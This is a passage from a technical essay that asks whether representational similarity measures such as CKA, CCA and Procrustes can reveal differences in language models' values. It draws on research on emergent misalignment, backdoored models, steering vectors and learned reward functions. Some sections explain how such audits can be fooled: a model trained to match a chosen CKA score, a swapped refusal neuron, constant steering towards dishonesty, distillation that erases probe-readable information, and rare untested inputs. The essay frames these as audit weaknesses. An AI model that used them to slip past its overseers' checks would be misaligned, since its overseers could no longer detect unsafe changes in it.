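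The two abilities conflict because networks with different starting weights share mainly their largest directions, as Kornblith and colleagues found. A measure that is sensitive to small directions therefore picks up a lot of random variation between networks, along with any small direction that matters.

Ding and colleagues also replaced the intuition that seeds shouldn't matter with a more general test. They collected a set of representations and measured an ability $f$, such as probe accuracy, for each. They took the representation $A$ with the highest score as a reference and calculated $|f(A)-f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A,B)$ for every other representation $B$. A good distance should rank the representations in roughly the same order as the differences in ability. The table gives the Spearman correlations for language models.

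| Source of the differences | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

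Procrustes was the most consistent measure, though seldom the best. The third row is encouraging because the distances partly predicted which models would fail on unusual sentences, even though the researchers recorded the activations on ordinary ones. The measures were close to useless in the last row, where the distance between two models that differed in how well they handled numbers could be no larger than the distance between two that did equally well.

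### Changing CKA without changing the network's answers

CKA can also report a large difference where hardly anything has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some inputs' activations move away from the rest. Let $S$ be a share $\rho$ of the inputs, with average activation $\bar x_S$. As the distance between $S$ and the other inputs grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

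$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

In the representation with 51 directions and 10,000 inputs, moving a single input of average size far enough can lower CKA to $0.0001\times1\times1.98\approx0.0002$. Yet CKA can stay at 0.9998 when a direction disappears for every input. Moving the one input would also bring the squared Procrustes distance close to 1.98, out of a possible 2.

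Such a move doesn't change what the network does if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the move. In one experiment, Davari and colleagues moved all the images of one class further from the others in a trained network's last hidden layer, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell quickly to near 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image had the same effect, but only at very large distances.

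They then retrained a network to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen map of CKA scores between its layers. The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. A version with the highest possible similarity between all layers got 85.5%, and one with the lowest got 85.4%. Versions whose maps were shaped like a Christmas tree and a goblin got 85.5% and 85.3%. In one altered network, they found that training had moved part of a single class away from everything else, as in the theorem.

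Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that the networks make the same mistakes, but their outputs evidently constrain the CKA score very little. Davari and colleagues say that many of these changes may not arise in ordinary use, and they warn mainly about models whose training the tester didn't control, such as downloaded ones. This matters for safety because a developer who knew that an auditor would check CKA could train a model to pass.

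### Same function, different geometry

Networks can also get low scores without anyone manipulating them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks that compute the same function can have a linear CKA close to zero just because they contain different numbers of copies of the same features. Suppose two networks use the same two features, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The first network has 100 copies of feature 1 and one of feature 2, and the second has the reverse. If the next layer divides its weights among the copies, the outputs are identical, but CKA is $200/10{,}001\approx0.02$. The paper's remedy, which resembles the canonicalisation of reward functions, is to remove duplicates and arbitrary scales before the comparison. This brings CKA back to 1.

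The symmetry of the inputs can have a similar effect. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* with four neurons that encode an angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred angle and not at all to angles 90° or more away. The preferred angles are 90° apart, and the first is arbitrary. If the neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and we test them at those same angles, each test angle activates one neuron, and the responses to any two different angles have a dot product of 0. If we shift all the preferences by 45° but keep the test angles the same, each test angle activates two neurons equally, and the responses to neighbouring angles have a dot product of 0.5. A suitable linear readout recovers the angle perfectly in both cases, but CKA between the two sets of responses is only 0.82 on these four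 inputs.

The same thing happened in networks that learned from data. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten character. The further apart two networks' preferred angles were, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91), but a network's preferred angles had almost no relationship with its reconstruction error (0.03). The effect shrinks when many neurons with broad responses cover the angles densely. If the task treats some angles differently from others, as reading an upright clock face does, then the difference in preferred angles matters and CKA is right to register it.

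No single measure has performed best across later benchmarks. The ReSi benchmark extends the approach of Ding and colleagues to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. It trains each network with ten seeds and checks whether the similarities within the 45 resulting pairs correlate with the differences in their accuracy or outputs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses ReSi to compare a new measure with 24 existing ones, notes that how well a measure performs depends heavily on the task. A team that wants to rely on one should repeat the test with its own models and the ability it cares about.

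### Should a measure ignore rotation?

All four measures ignore rotation. Kornblith and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that training has no preferred directions. If a network's random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, gradient descent on rotated activations produces the same range of outcomes as on the original ones.

That argument is weaker for modern language models. Developers usually train them with the Adam algorithm, which adjusts the step size separately for every parameter, so its results depend on the axes. Caples and Neuhaus describe how some dimensions of language models' activations are much larger than others, although theory predicts no such difference. Researchers at Anthropic had ruled out several other causes, leaving Adam as the main suspected cause. Activation functions such as ReLU also depend on the axes, because they work on one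 neuron at a time. ReLU outputs are never negative, but rotating them usually makes some negative, so no ReLU layer could have produced most of the rotated versions that CKA treats as equivalent.

Ignoring rotation also assumes that individual neurons have no special meaning. Klabunde and colleagues note that ignoring rotation makes no sense when a representation's axes do have meaning, for example in word vectors with an axis from "bright" to "dark". For years most interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons had no such meaning. They believed in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

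Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (newsroomamerica.com, 2026). Improving the model's architecture, without changing its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

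Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion about language models in work at Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases (the program is John the Ripper). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

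Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the essay with evidence that only a few neurons matter for each token, but this evidence comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there may be too many to interpret even if each one is readable.

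If neurons do have individual meanings, a measure that ignores rotation can miss a serious difference. Suppose fine-tuning swaps the activations of a neuron that detects harmful requests and one that detects recipes, and leaves the later layers alone. The model now refuses recipe requests and answers harmful ones. A swap is an orthogonal transformation, so when the original and fine-tuned models are compared at that layer, CKA, CCA and RSA are still 1 and the Procrustes distance is still 0.

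In this situation, a measure doesn't even need to ignore the order of the neurons. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so neuron 5 in one version corresponds to neuron 5 in the other. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron. They found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Their test cases included models with backdoors and models that had acquired traits through subliminal learning.

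For two separately trained models, the case for ignoring rotation is still fairly strong. Two networks can each have readable neurons without having the same ones, and earlier attempts to match neurons between networks did badly. But those attempts compared neurons by their activations. Matching them by what they contribute to the output, as Shone and Dunlap's work suggests, might do better.

### The objection from model stitching

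Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers take the first layers of network 1 and the last layers of network 2, join them with a simple trainable layer, and check how well the combined network does the task.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) uses stitching to criticise CKA. Rotating the activations that enter network 2 leaves CKA unchanged but usually ruins the combined network, because network 2's weights are fitted to the original directions. More surprisingly, according to the paper, some stitched networks do the task well even though CKA between the activations they pass on and the ones network 2 normally receives has dropped significantly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with a newer form of stitching and finds that the two can differ considerably.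 It adds that a stitching score is a level of task performance, while a CKA value has no intuitive meaning.

The first criticism shows that two representations with a high CKA may not be interchangeable as they stand, but it doesn't show that a measure should never ignore rotation, because stitching usually ignores it too. If the joining layer can apply any linear map, training it will undo a rotation and also the stretching that CKA detects. In the recipe example, such a layer would learn to swap the two neurons back, and the combined network would work perfectly even though the fine-tuned model itself is dangerous. To catch that change, a tester has to connect the two halves directly, which makes sense only when one model descends from the other.

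Stitching is better at detecting a deleted direction, because the joining layer can't restore lost information. But the score will fall only if network 2 uses that information and the task requires it. If the direction marks harmful requests and the test contains only ordinary questions, the stitched network will score as well as before.

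## Whether similar outputs and similar representations go together

Comparing activations appeals to people worried about hidden values because it doesn't require guessing which prompt would make two models behave differently. A representation score can replace a comparison of values only if models that make similar choices get high scores and models that make different choices get low ones. Most of the research on this concerns outputs in general, not values, and it shows that neither condition holds without strong assumptions.

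### Models with identical outputs

A language model's final step turns its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The model has an embedding $f(x)$ for the text so far and an unembedding $g(y)$ for each possible token, both of them lists of $M$ numbers. Their dot product is the token's logit, and the probabilities are

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)^\top g(y')}}.$$

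Many image classifiers have the same form, with classes in place of tokens.

Suppose two such models give every token the same probability after every text. Then, under a condition that large models usually meet, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. This result is known as linear identifiability, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, take it as their starting point. The proof is short. For any token $y$ and a fixed token $y_0$,

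$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)^\top\left(g(y)-g(y_0)\right).$$

Choose $M$ tokens and make the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ the columns of a matrix $L$. The second model has the same log ratios, so $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$, and therefore $f(x)=L^{-\top}L'^\top f'(x)$.

The last step works only if $L$ is invertible. This is part of the diversity condition, which requires both the embeddings and the unembedding differences to span all $M$ dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it has enough tokens. The two models can have different architectures, but their embeddings must have the same dimension. The theorem covers only the last layer, and nobody has an equivalent for earlier layers.

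The linear map may stretch some directions far more than others. CCA ignores this stretching and gives the two models a perfect score, while CKA can be close to zero. For someone who cares only about outputs, the low CKA is a false alarm. Kornblith and colleagues objected that CCA becomes useless when neurons outnumber inputs, but a tester can avoid that problem by using enough inputs. Nielsen and colleagues don't claim that ignoring linear maps is right for every purpose.

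### Nearly identical outputs, different representations

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so the theorem is useful in practice only if something like it holds for models whose outputs are merely close. It does not hold when closeness means a small KL divergence. The 2025 paper proves this with a construction in which all unembeddings have the same length $\rho$ and each input's embedding is closest in direction to the unembedding of its correct answer. A second model rearranges the unembeddings and moves each embedding along with its answer. As $\rho$ grows, both models become certain of the same answers and the KL divergence goes to zero. The embeddings do not change as $\rho$ grows, and for some rearrangements no linear map comes close to turning one model's embeddings into the other's.

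For example, five answers could lie at equal distances around a circle, in the order A, B, C, D, E for one model and A, D, B, E, C for the other. Each embedding has length 1 and points exactly at its answer, and each answer is correct equally often.

| Length $\rho$ | Probability of the correct answer | KL divergence | Distance between logits | CCA and CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 0.65 | 6.7 | 0 |
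| 10 | 99.8% | 0.022 | 22.4 | 0 |
| 20 | 99.9998% | 0.00004 | 44.7 | 0 |

The models differ only in how they rank the wrong answers. When A is correct, one model's joint second choices are B and E, and the other's are C and D. If a filter blocked A, they would give different answers, as systems 1 and 2 did in the first worked example once A was unavailable. In this case the representation scores reflect a real difference that barely affects the KL divergence.

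The same construction shows that two models can both fit their training data almost perfectly and still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues looked for this in practice by repeatedly training a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the average CCA correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

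This experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical. Two dimensions also leave each cluster little room for neighbours, and thousands of dimensions would leave more. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so large models may be more alike than the theorem guarantees.

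### Why logits do better

KL divergence weights each answer by its probability, so it hardly registers disagreements about answers that both models consider very unlikely. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits directly instead. If $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the two models' lists of logits, each shifted to have an average of zero, the distance is

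$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2.$$

In the circle example this distance grows with $\rho$ while the KL divergence shrinks. A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations, because

$$\text{mean CCA}\ge1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{M\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of one model's logits along the least variable of their $M$ directions. If a model has a direction that barely affects its logits, $\mu$ is tiny and the guarantee is weak.

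KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no answer's probability ever falls below some number $\tau$:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{\text{KL}}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then allow a logit distance of about 150. The probabilities of unlikely tokens are usually much smaller than 1/50,000, so the real limit is looser.

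The difference matters for distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise KL divergence and others to match the teacher's logits. One dataset contained artificial images of birds from 33 classes, each with a labelled attribute such as the colour of its crest. The researchers tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attribute from each model's embeddings. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

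| Model | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy on attribute | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The first student names birds slightly better than its teacher, but it has lost nearly all the linearly readable information about the birds' attributes. If a safety team used a linear probe to detect harmful requests to a model, distilling that model could make such a probe impossible without visibly changing the answers.

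However, the results don't prove that KL divergence itself caused the gap. On this dataset and an artificial one, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so poor optimisation may explain some of the gap. The team also didn't test language models. A drawback of matching logits is that it gives very unlikely answers as much weight as likely ones, and the teacher's logits for unlikely answers may be mostly noise.

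### What similar representations guarantee

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove a result in the other direction, from similar representations to similar outputs. Usable information is the information that a limited predictor, such as a linear classifier, can extract from a representation. For a given task, it is measured by how much access to the representation reduces the lowest average loss that such predictors can reach.

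Two representations are functionally similar for a task if a predictor that has one of them gains no usable information about the answer from the other. They are representationally similar if the same holds for information about the input. Since the input determines the answer, representational similarity implies functional similarity for every such task, as long as combining two allowed predictors yields another allowed one. The reverse is false, because two networks can solve a task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details.

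To turn this into a score, Almudévar and Ortega predict each representation from the other and take the lower of the two shares of variance explained. They computed it for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. As the score approached 1, a network stitched together from the two became almost certain to keep at least 95% of its accuracy. Many pairs with low scores also met this threshold. In simple fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked the version of the score that allows only rotation and scaling, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. The study included no Transformers.

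The guarantee covers what a suitable output layer could compute from each representation, but not what the two models actually output, which is crucial for comparing values. Take a model with embeddings $f(x)$ and unembeddings $g(y)$, and build a second one with embeddings $-f(x)$ and the same unembeddings. Every logit changes sign, so the first model's most likely answer is the second's least likely. Yet the unembeddings are identical, and CKA and CCA give the embeddings a perfect score because reversing the sign is an orthogonal transformation. Nielsen and colleagues make the general point in their 2026 paper that perfect CCA scores for both the embeddings and the unembeddings don't ensure equal outputs. Comparing the models' choices requires checking how each model's embeddings and unembeddings combine, which can be done by comparing logits.

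A score slightly below 1 also doesn't rule out a missing direction, because deleting the 1% direction from the earlier example would still leave the share of variance explained at 0.99. Classifying ordinary images probably depends on directions that carry more of the variance, which may be why scores near 1 predicted success so well in these experiments.

CKA can also be low for networks that work well together. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* describes stitching a network to itself through a linear layer. The layer initially leaves its input unchanged, and is then trained to lower CKA between its input and output while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers stitched separately trained networks of the same general type, CKA averaged 0.92. By this measure, a network could be less similar to a working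 version of itself than to a different network.

In a related experiment, the team limited the stitching layer to passing on 4, 8 or 16 directions. Layers trained on the task did better than layers designed to preserve as much variance as possible, so the directions with the most variance were not the most useful for the task. The paper also cites work on networks that learn tasks in sequence, in which CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

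### Traits that lie along a few directions

Several studies suggest that a language model's character traits depend on only a few directions in its activations, so large directions may be a worse guide to its values than to what image classifiers need.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code written without warning the user, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that these misaligned models share a linear direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that interventions along such directions change how models behave. It also traces the directions to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Three of the five most important heads were the same in every fine-tuned model. Restoring the original contributions of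 each model's five most important heads reduced misaligned answers more than doing the same for comparable heads chosen at random.

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, apply the same idea to traits in general. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language, then subtracts the model's average activation when it doesn't display the trait from its average when it does. Developers can monitor how far activations move along the resulting vector, and can steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to strengthen the trait or subtracting one to suppress it.

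CKA ignores steering that adds the same vector to the activations for every input, because this changes only their average, which CKA subtracts before comparing them. However strongly somebody steers a model towards dishonesty this way at one layer, CKA between that layer's activations before and after is exactly 1, the score for identical representations. The versions of CCA, Procrustes distance and RSA described earlier also miss this change. Comparing later layers can reveal it because they don't respond linearly. A trait that affects only some inputs does add some variance along its direction, but CKA gives almost no weight to directions with little variance.

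*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the idea that safety has its own directions. It found that activations for harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions, with no sign of a separate region for safety. Trait directions could still exist, since two sets of activations can share their main directions and still separate along a minor one. But a simple projection may not isolate everything relevant to safety.

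*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests instead that fine-tuning on insecure code removes a model's alignment without teaching it new goals. The misaligned model gave harmful text about the same probability as the base model, which had no alignment training. A tester might learn more from comparing a suspect model with both its aligned version and its base model than from a single similarity score.

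### CKA between a model and a less safe version

No one appears to have published a measurement of CKA between a model and an emergently misaligned version of it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning with no harmful content. The 3-billion-parameter model went from fulfilling 10% of harmful requests to 20%, and the 7-billion-parameter model went from 13% to 25%. They then measured CKA between each layer before fine-tuning and the same layer after, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

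| Model | Layer | CKA on harmful prompts | CKA on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 5 | 0.974 | 0.988 |
| | 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 |
| | 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 |
| 7 billion parameters | 5 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| | 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 |
| | 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 |

CKA clearly detected the fine-tuning, so it can detect at least some changes that accompany a loss of safety. But the lowest scores are in the last layers, where representations of harmless prompts changed about as much as those of harmful ones, or more. Learning to write long chains of reasoning could explain much of that change. A harmless fine-tune might score just as low, so a low score alone would not reliably indicate a loss of safety.

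At layer 23 of the smaller model, CKA fell 2.27 times as far on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues used this ratio to choose which layers to repair. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along a single direction in each chosen layer, the one separating refusal from compliance. In the larger model, penalising five layers brought the share of harmful requests fulfilled down to 11%. The smaller model needed fourteen layers to return to 10%, because penalising only seven let the later ones keep moving. The penalty doesn't directly restrict any other direction, so a repaired model could still differ greatly from the original by CKA.

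The team also trained linear probes on the activations. A probe for whether a request was harmful was about 98% accurate both before and after fine-tuning. A probe for whether the model would refuse was more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome in the original models, but not in the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models evidently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but responded to them differently.

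The second probe may have failed for a simpler reason. The fine-tuned models often reasoned at length before answering, and nearly all the harmful answers came after such reasoning. About two thirds of the reasoning traces that led to harmful answers mentioned safety or ethics. If a model makes its decision while reasoning, the decision may not yet exist in the activations at the end of the prompt, in which case no comparison of those activations could find it.

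These results come from a narrow set of cases. Two attempts with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't reproduce the effect, nor did tests with one Gemma and one Ministral model.

### Do large models' representations converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. If it were true, one might hope that large models' values were converging too.

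In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the evidence was an artefact of model size. The bias in CKA described earlier makes wider models look more alike by chance. Deeper models also have more chances of a high score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest result.

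Their correction is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations for a picture of a dog might be paired with the other model's activations for a caption about a bridge. They recompute the score for many random shuffles and find a threshold $t$ that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. When the original analysis reports a maximum over layers, they take the same maximum for every shuffle. The corrected score is

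$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-t}{1-t},\,0\right),$$

if the highest possible score is 1. A raw score of 0.95 with a threshold of 0.92 becomes 0.375.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the 2024 analysis on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 matched images and texts. They then checked how closely similarity to the vision models tracked the language models' ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, corrected |
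|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure is the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. For unrelated models, it would be $10/1023$, or about 1%, whatever their width. More capable models agreed more on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. The team therefore proposes an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that representations converge only in these local relationships. The language models tested were BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, which are several years old, so the study doesn't show whether the pattern holds for the frontier models of 2026.

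The same correction would help when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Zhu and colleagues used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts on models with at least 2,048 neurons per layer, so their CKA scores may be too high unless they used a debiased formula. Comparing the scores for harmful and harmless prompts is probably safer than relying on either score alone, because both are computed from the same number of prompts and neurons.

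Even full convergence in the Platonic sense wouldn't show that models have the same values. Both hypotheses concern how models represent the world, and agents with opposite goals can benefit from the same representation. For example, a model trying to protect a user's files and one trying to destroy the important ones both need to represent which files are important. Two models may also represent exactly the same requests as similar but refuse different ones.

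Convergence might still make values easier to compare. If models represent honesty or harm in similar ways, researchers could find the direction for one of these concepts in one model and look for its counterpart in another, much as they have found similar directions across misaligned fine-tunes. They would then have to measure how each model's activations move along that direction and how this affects its choices, because a model that seeks harm and one that avoids it could both represent harm with the same direction.

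## The inputs a comparison never sees

Every measure so far depends on its coverage, meaning the inputs it includes and their weights. Many of these measures are simple averages. If $d(x)$ is the difference between the systems on input $x$ and $w(x)$ is the weight of that input, the score is

$$D=\sum_x w(x)\,d(x).$$

An input with zero weight adds nothing to this sum, no matter how much the systems differ on it. CKA and the Pearson distance have more complicated formulas, but they also use only the inputs somebody chose to include.

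| What the measure compares | Inputs | A difference that the choice of inputs can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions | Transitions | A huge reward in a state with no weight |
| Preference models | Prompts and answers | Scores for answers that nobody has written yet |
| Behaviour | Situations | A harmful action in an untested situation |
| Representations | Inputs that activate the network | A direction that only other inputs activate |

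### Which vowels to compare

Researchers who study representations have argued for years about which transformations a measure should ignore. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) argue in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that the choice of inputs can matter more. A measure's invariances describe how it treats a table of activations or distances, but someone must first decide what goes into that table.

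To find out how much this decision matters, the researchers needed a case where they knew the right answer independently of the models, so they chose vowels. Every vowel has two main resonances, called formants, which depend on tongue position. Standard signal processing can measure them from a recording, which places each vowel on a two-dimensional map. The researchers used recordings in fifteen languages, from Spanish with five vowel categories to English with twenty-eight.

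The researchers tested twenty-seven representations of the same audio. Eight came from pre-trained speech and audio models, four from networks that compress sound, nine from untrained networks with random weights, and two from an image model run at two frame rates. The other four involved no learning. For each representation, they averaged the activations for each vowel category and calculated the distances between categories. The score was the rank correlation between these distances and the distances on the formant map. The median score was 0.90 for the pre-trained models, 0.85 for simple spectral features and 0.50 for the untrained networks.

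The effect of interest was how far pre-trained models led spectral features. In English, one speech model led one set of spectral features by 0.0545 on average. But if two people each picked five English vowels at random, the leads they measured would differ by an average of 0.146, more than two and a half times the average lead.

| Number of vowel categories | Average lead | Standard deviation between selections |
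|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 (all) | 0.059 | |

The number of categories had almost no effect on the average lead, but it had a large effect on how far a single selection could stray from that average. If the leads are roughly normally distributed, about 35% of five-vowel selections would put the spectral features ahead, compared with about 10% of twelve-vowel selections and fewer than 1% of twenty-vowel selections. Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, because any two selections of twenty from twenty-eight share at least twelve vowels. Unrealistic selections don't explain the variation at five categories, because the standard deviation fell by just 22% when Khaous and Wisniewski kept only selections about as spread out as the vowels of real languages.

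Merging the recordings' twenty-eight English categories into twelve raised every representation's score, by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest but only 0.03 for the six strongest. The coarser categories therefore made weak representations look better than they were.

Phoneticians also tend to discard very short vowels, whose formants are hard to measure. In Polish, the only language in which the spectral features did better, raising the minimum vowel length from 0 to 100 milliseconds shrank the gap from −0.047 to −0.002. Across languages, such effects correlated only weakly (0.12) with how much the filter changed the mix of vowels, so the only reliable way to measure a filter's effect is to repeat the comparison with different cut-offs.

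The rankings of models were more stable than their scores. For the sixteen trained and spectral representations, rankings from two random selections of fourteen vowels had an average correlation of 0.84, but with only five vowels the correlation was 0.31. Switching from RSA to Procrustes on the full English set changed the ranking more than choosing a different fourteen vowels did, with a correlation of 0.64.

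The general argument applies to values too, because a measure of values also takes its inputs as given. The specific numbers do not apply. The main result comes from English alone and concerns averages over many recordings in each category. A study that sorts hundreds of dilemmas into ten broad values is similar, but a study that compares models prompt by prompt has no groups to choose, so only the choice of prompts matters. Values also have no equivalent of the formant map, so if two sets of dilemmas give different similarity scores for the same pair of models, no independent measurement can show which set is better.

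### Rare inputs and averages

If two systems behave identically on 9,999 of every 10,000 inputs and completely differently on the remaining one, their average disagreement is 0.0001. Over ten million uses each, they would diverge about 1,000 times. These differences are harmless if they only affect how a table is formatted, but not if one system deletes a company's backups.

A random test can easily miss such a difference. With 1,000 inputs, there is a 90% chance that none of them separates the systems. The chance is 37% with 10,000 inputs and falls to 5% with about 30,000. As a rule of thumb, if two systems agree on all of $n$ random inputs, a tester can be 95% confident only that they disagree on fewer than about $3/n$ of all inputs. Agreement on all of 1,000 inputs is therefore compatible with 30,000 divergences in ten million uses.

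The alternative is a worst-case distance, the largest $d(x)$ over all inputs. In the example it is 1, no matter how rare the input is. But testing can only establish a lower limit for it, since the worst input may be one that nobody tried. It also causes many false alarms, because any two separately trained language models probably give opposite answers to some question on which both are nearly undecided. Almost every pair would therefore score close to 1.

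Between these extremes, a tester can sort inputs into groups and report the highest group average:

$$\max_g\frac{\sum_{x\in g}w(x)\,d(x)}{\sum_{x\in g}w(x)}.$$

If requests to delete files make up one input in 1,000 and include every input on which the two systems diverge, the average for that group is 0.1, compared with 0.0001 across all inputs. Averaging by group works only if somebody has thought of the right group.

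Inputs that are rare in a test may also be common in use. If $q(x)$ is the weight of each input in deployment, then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,d(x)\le\max_x\frac{q(x)}{w(x)}\sum_x w(x)\,d(x).$$

So if no input becomes more than 100 times as common as it was in the test, the average disagreement can rise from 0.0001 to at most 0.01. This ratio has the same role as the factor $K$ in EPIC's regret bound. If the test gave no weight to some deployment input, there is no such limit. An attacker who finds one input that makes a system misbehave can send it every time, so its rarity in ordinary use offers little protection.

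### Small errors that grow under optimisation

Developers usually measure a learned reward function's error on data collected before they use the function to train a system. That training then makes high-scoring answers more common, including answers that score highly only by mistake.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 possible answers, all equally common in the data. One is worthless, with a true reward of 0, and the others have a true reward of 1. The learned reward function is right about the good answers but scores the worthless one 2. Its average error is 0.0002, yet an agent that maximises it always chooses the worthless answer, so the agent's regret is as large as possible.

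Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possibility. But they also proved that for any fixed error, however small, some data distributions still allow high regret. In the example, the worthless answer needs a score of at least 1 to win, so an average error below 0.0001 would rule this failure out. If that answer made up only one in a million of the data, the error would have to be below 0.000001. A developer who doesn't know how rare the dangerous answers are can't tell how small the error needs to be.

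Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the reference policy gives all 10,000 answers equally often, a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ still lets the worthless answer's probability rise from 0.01% to 69%.

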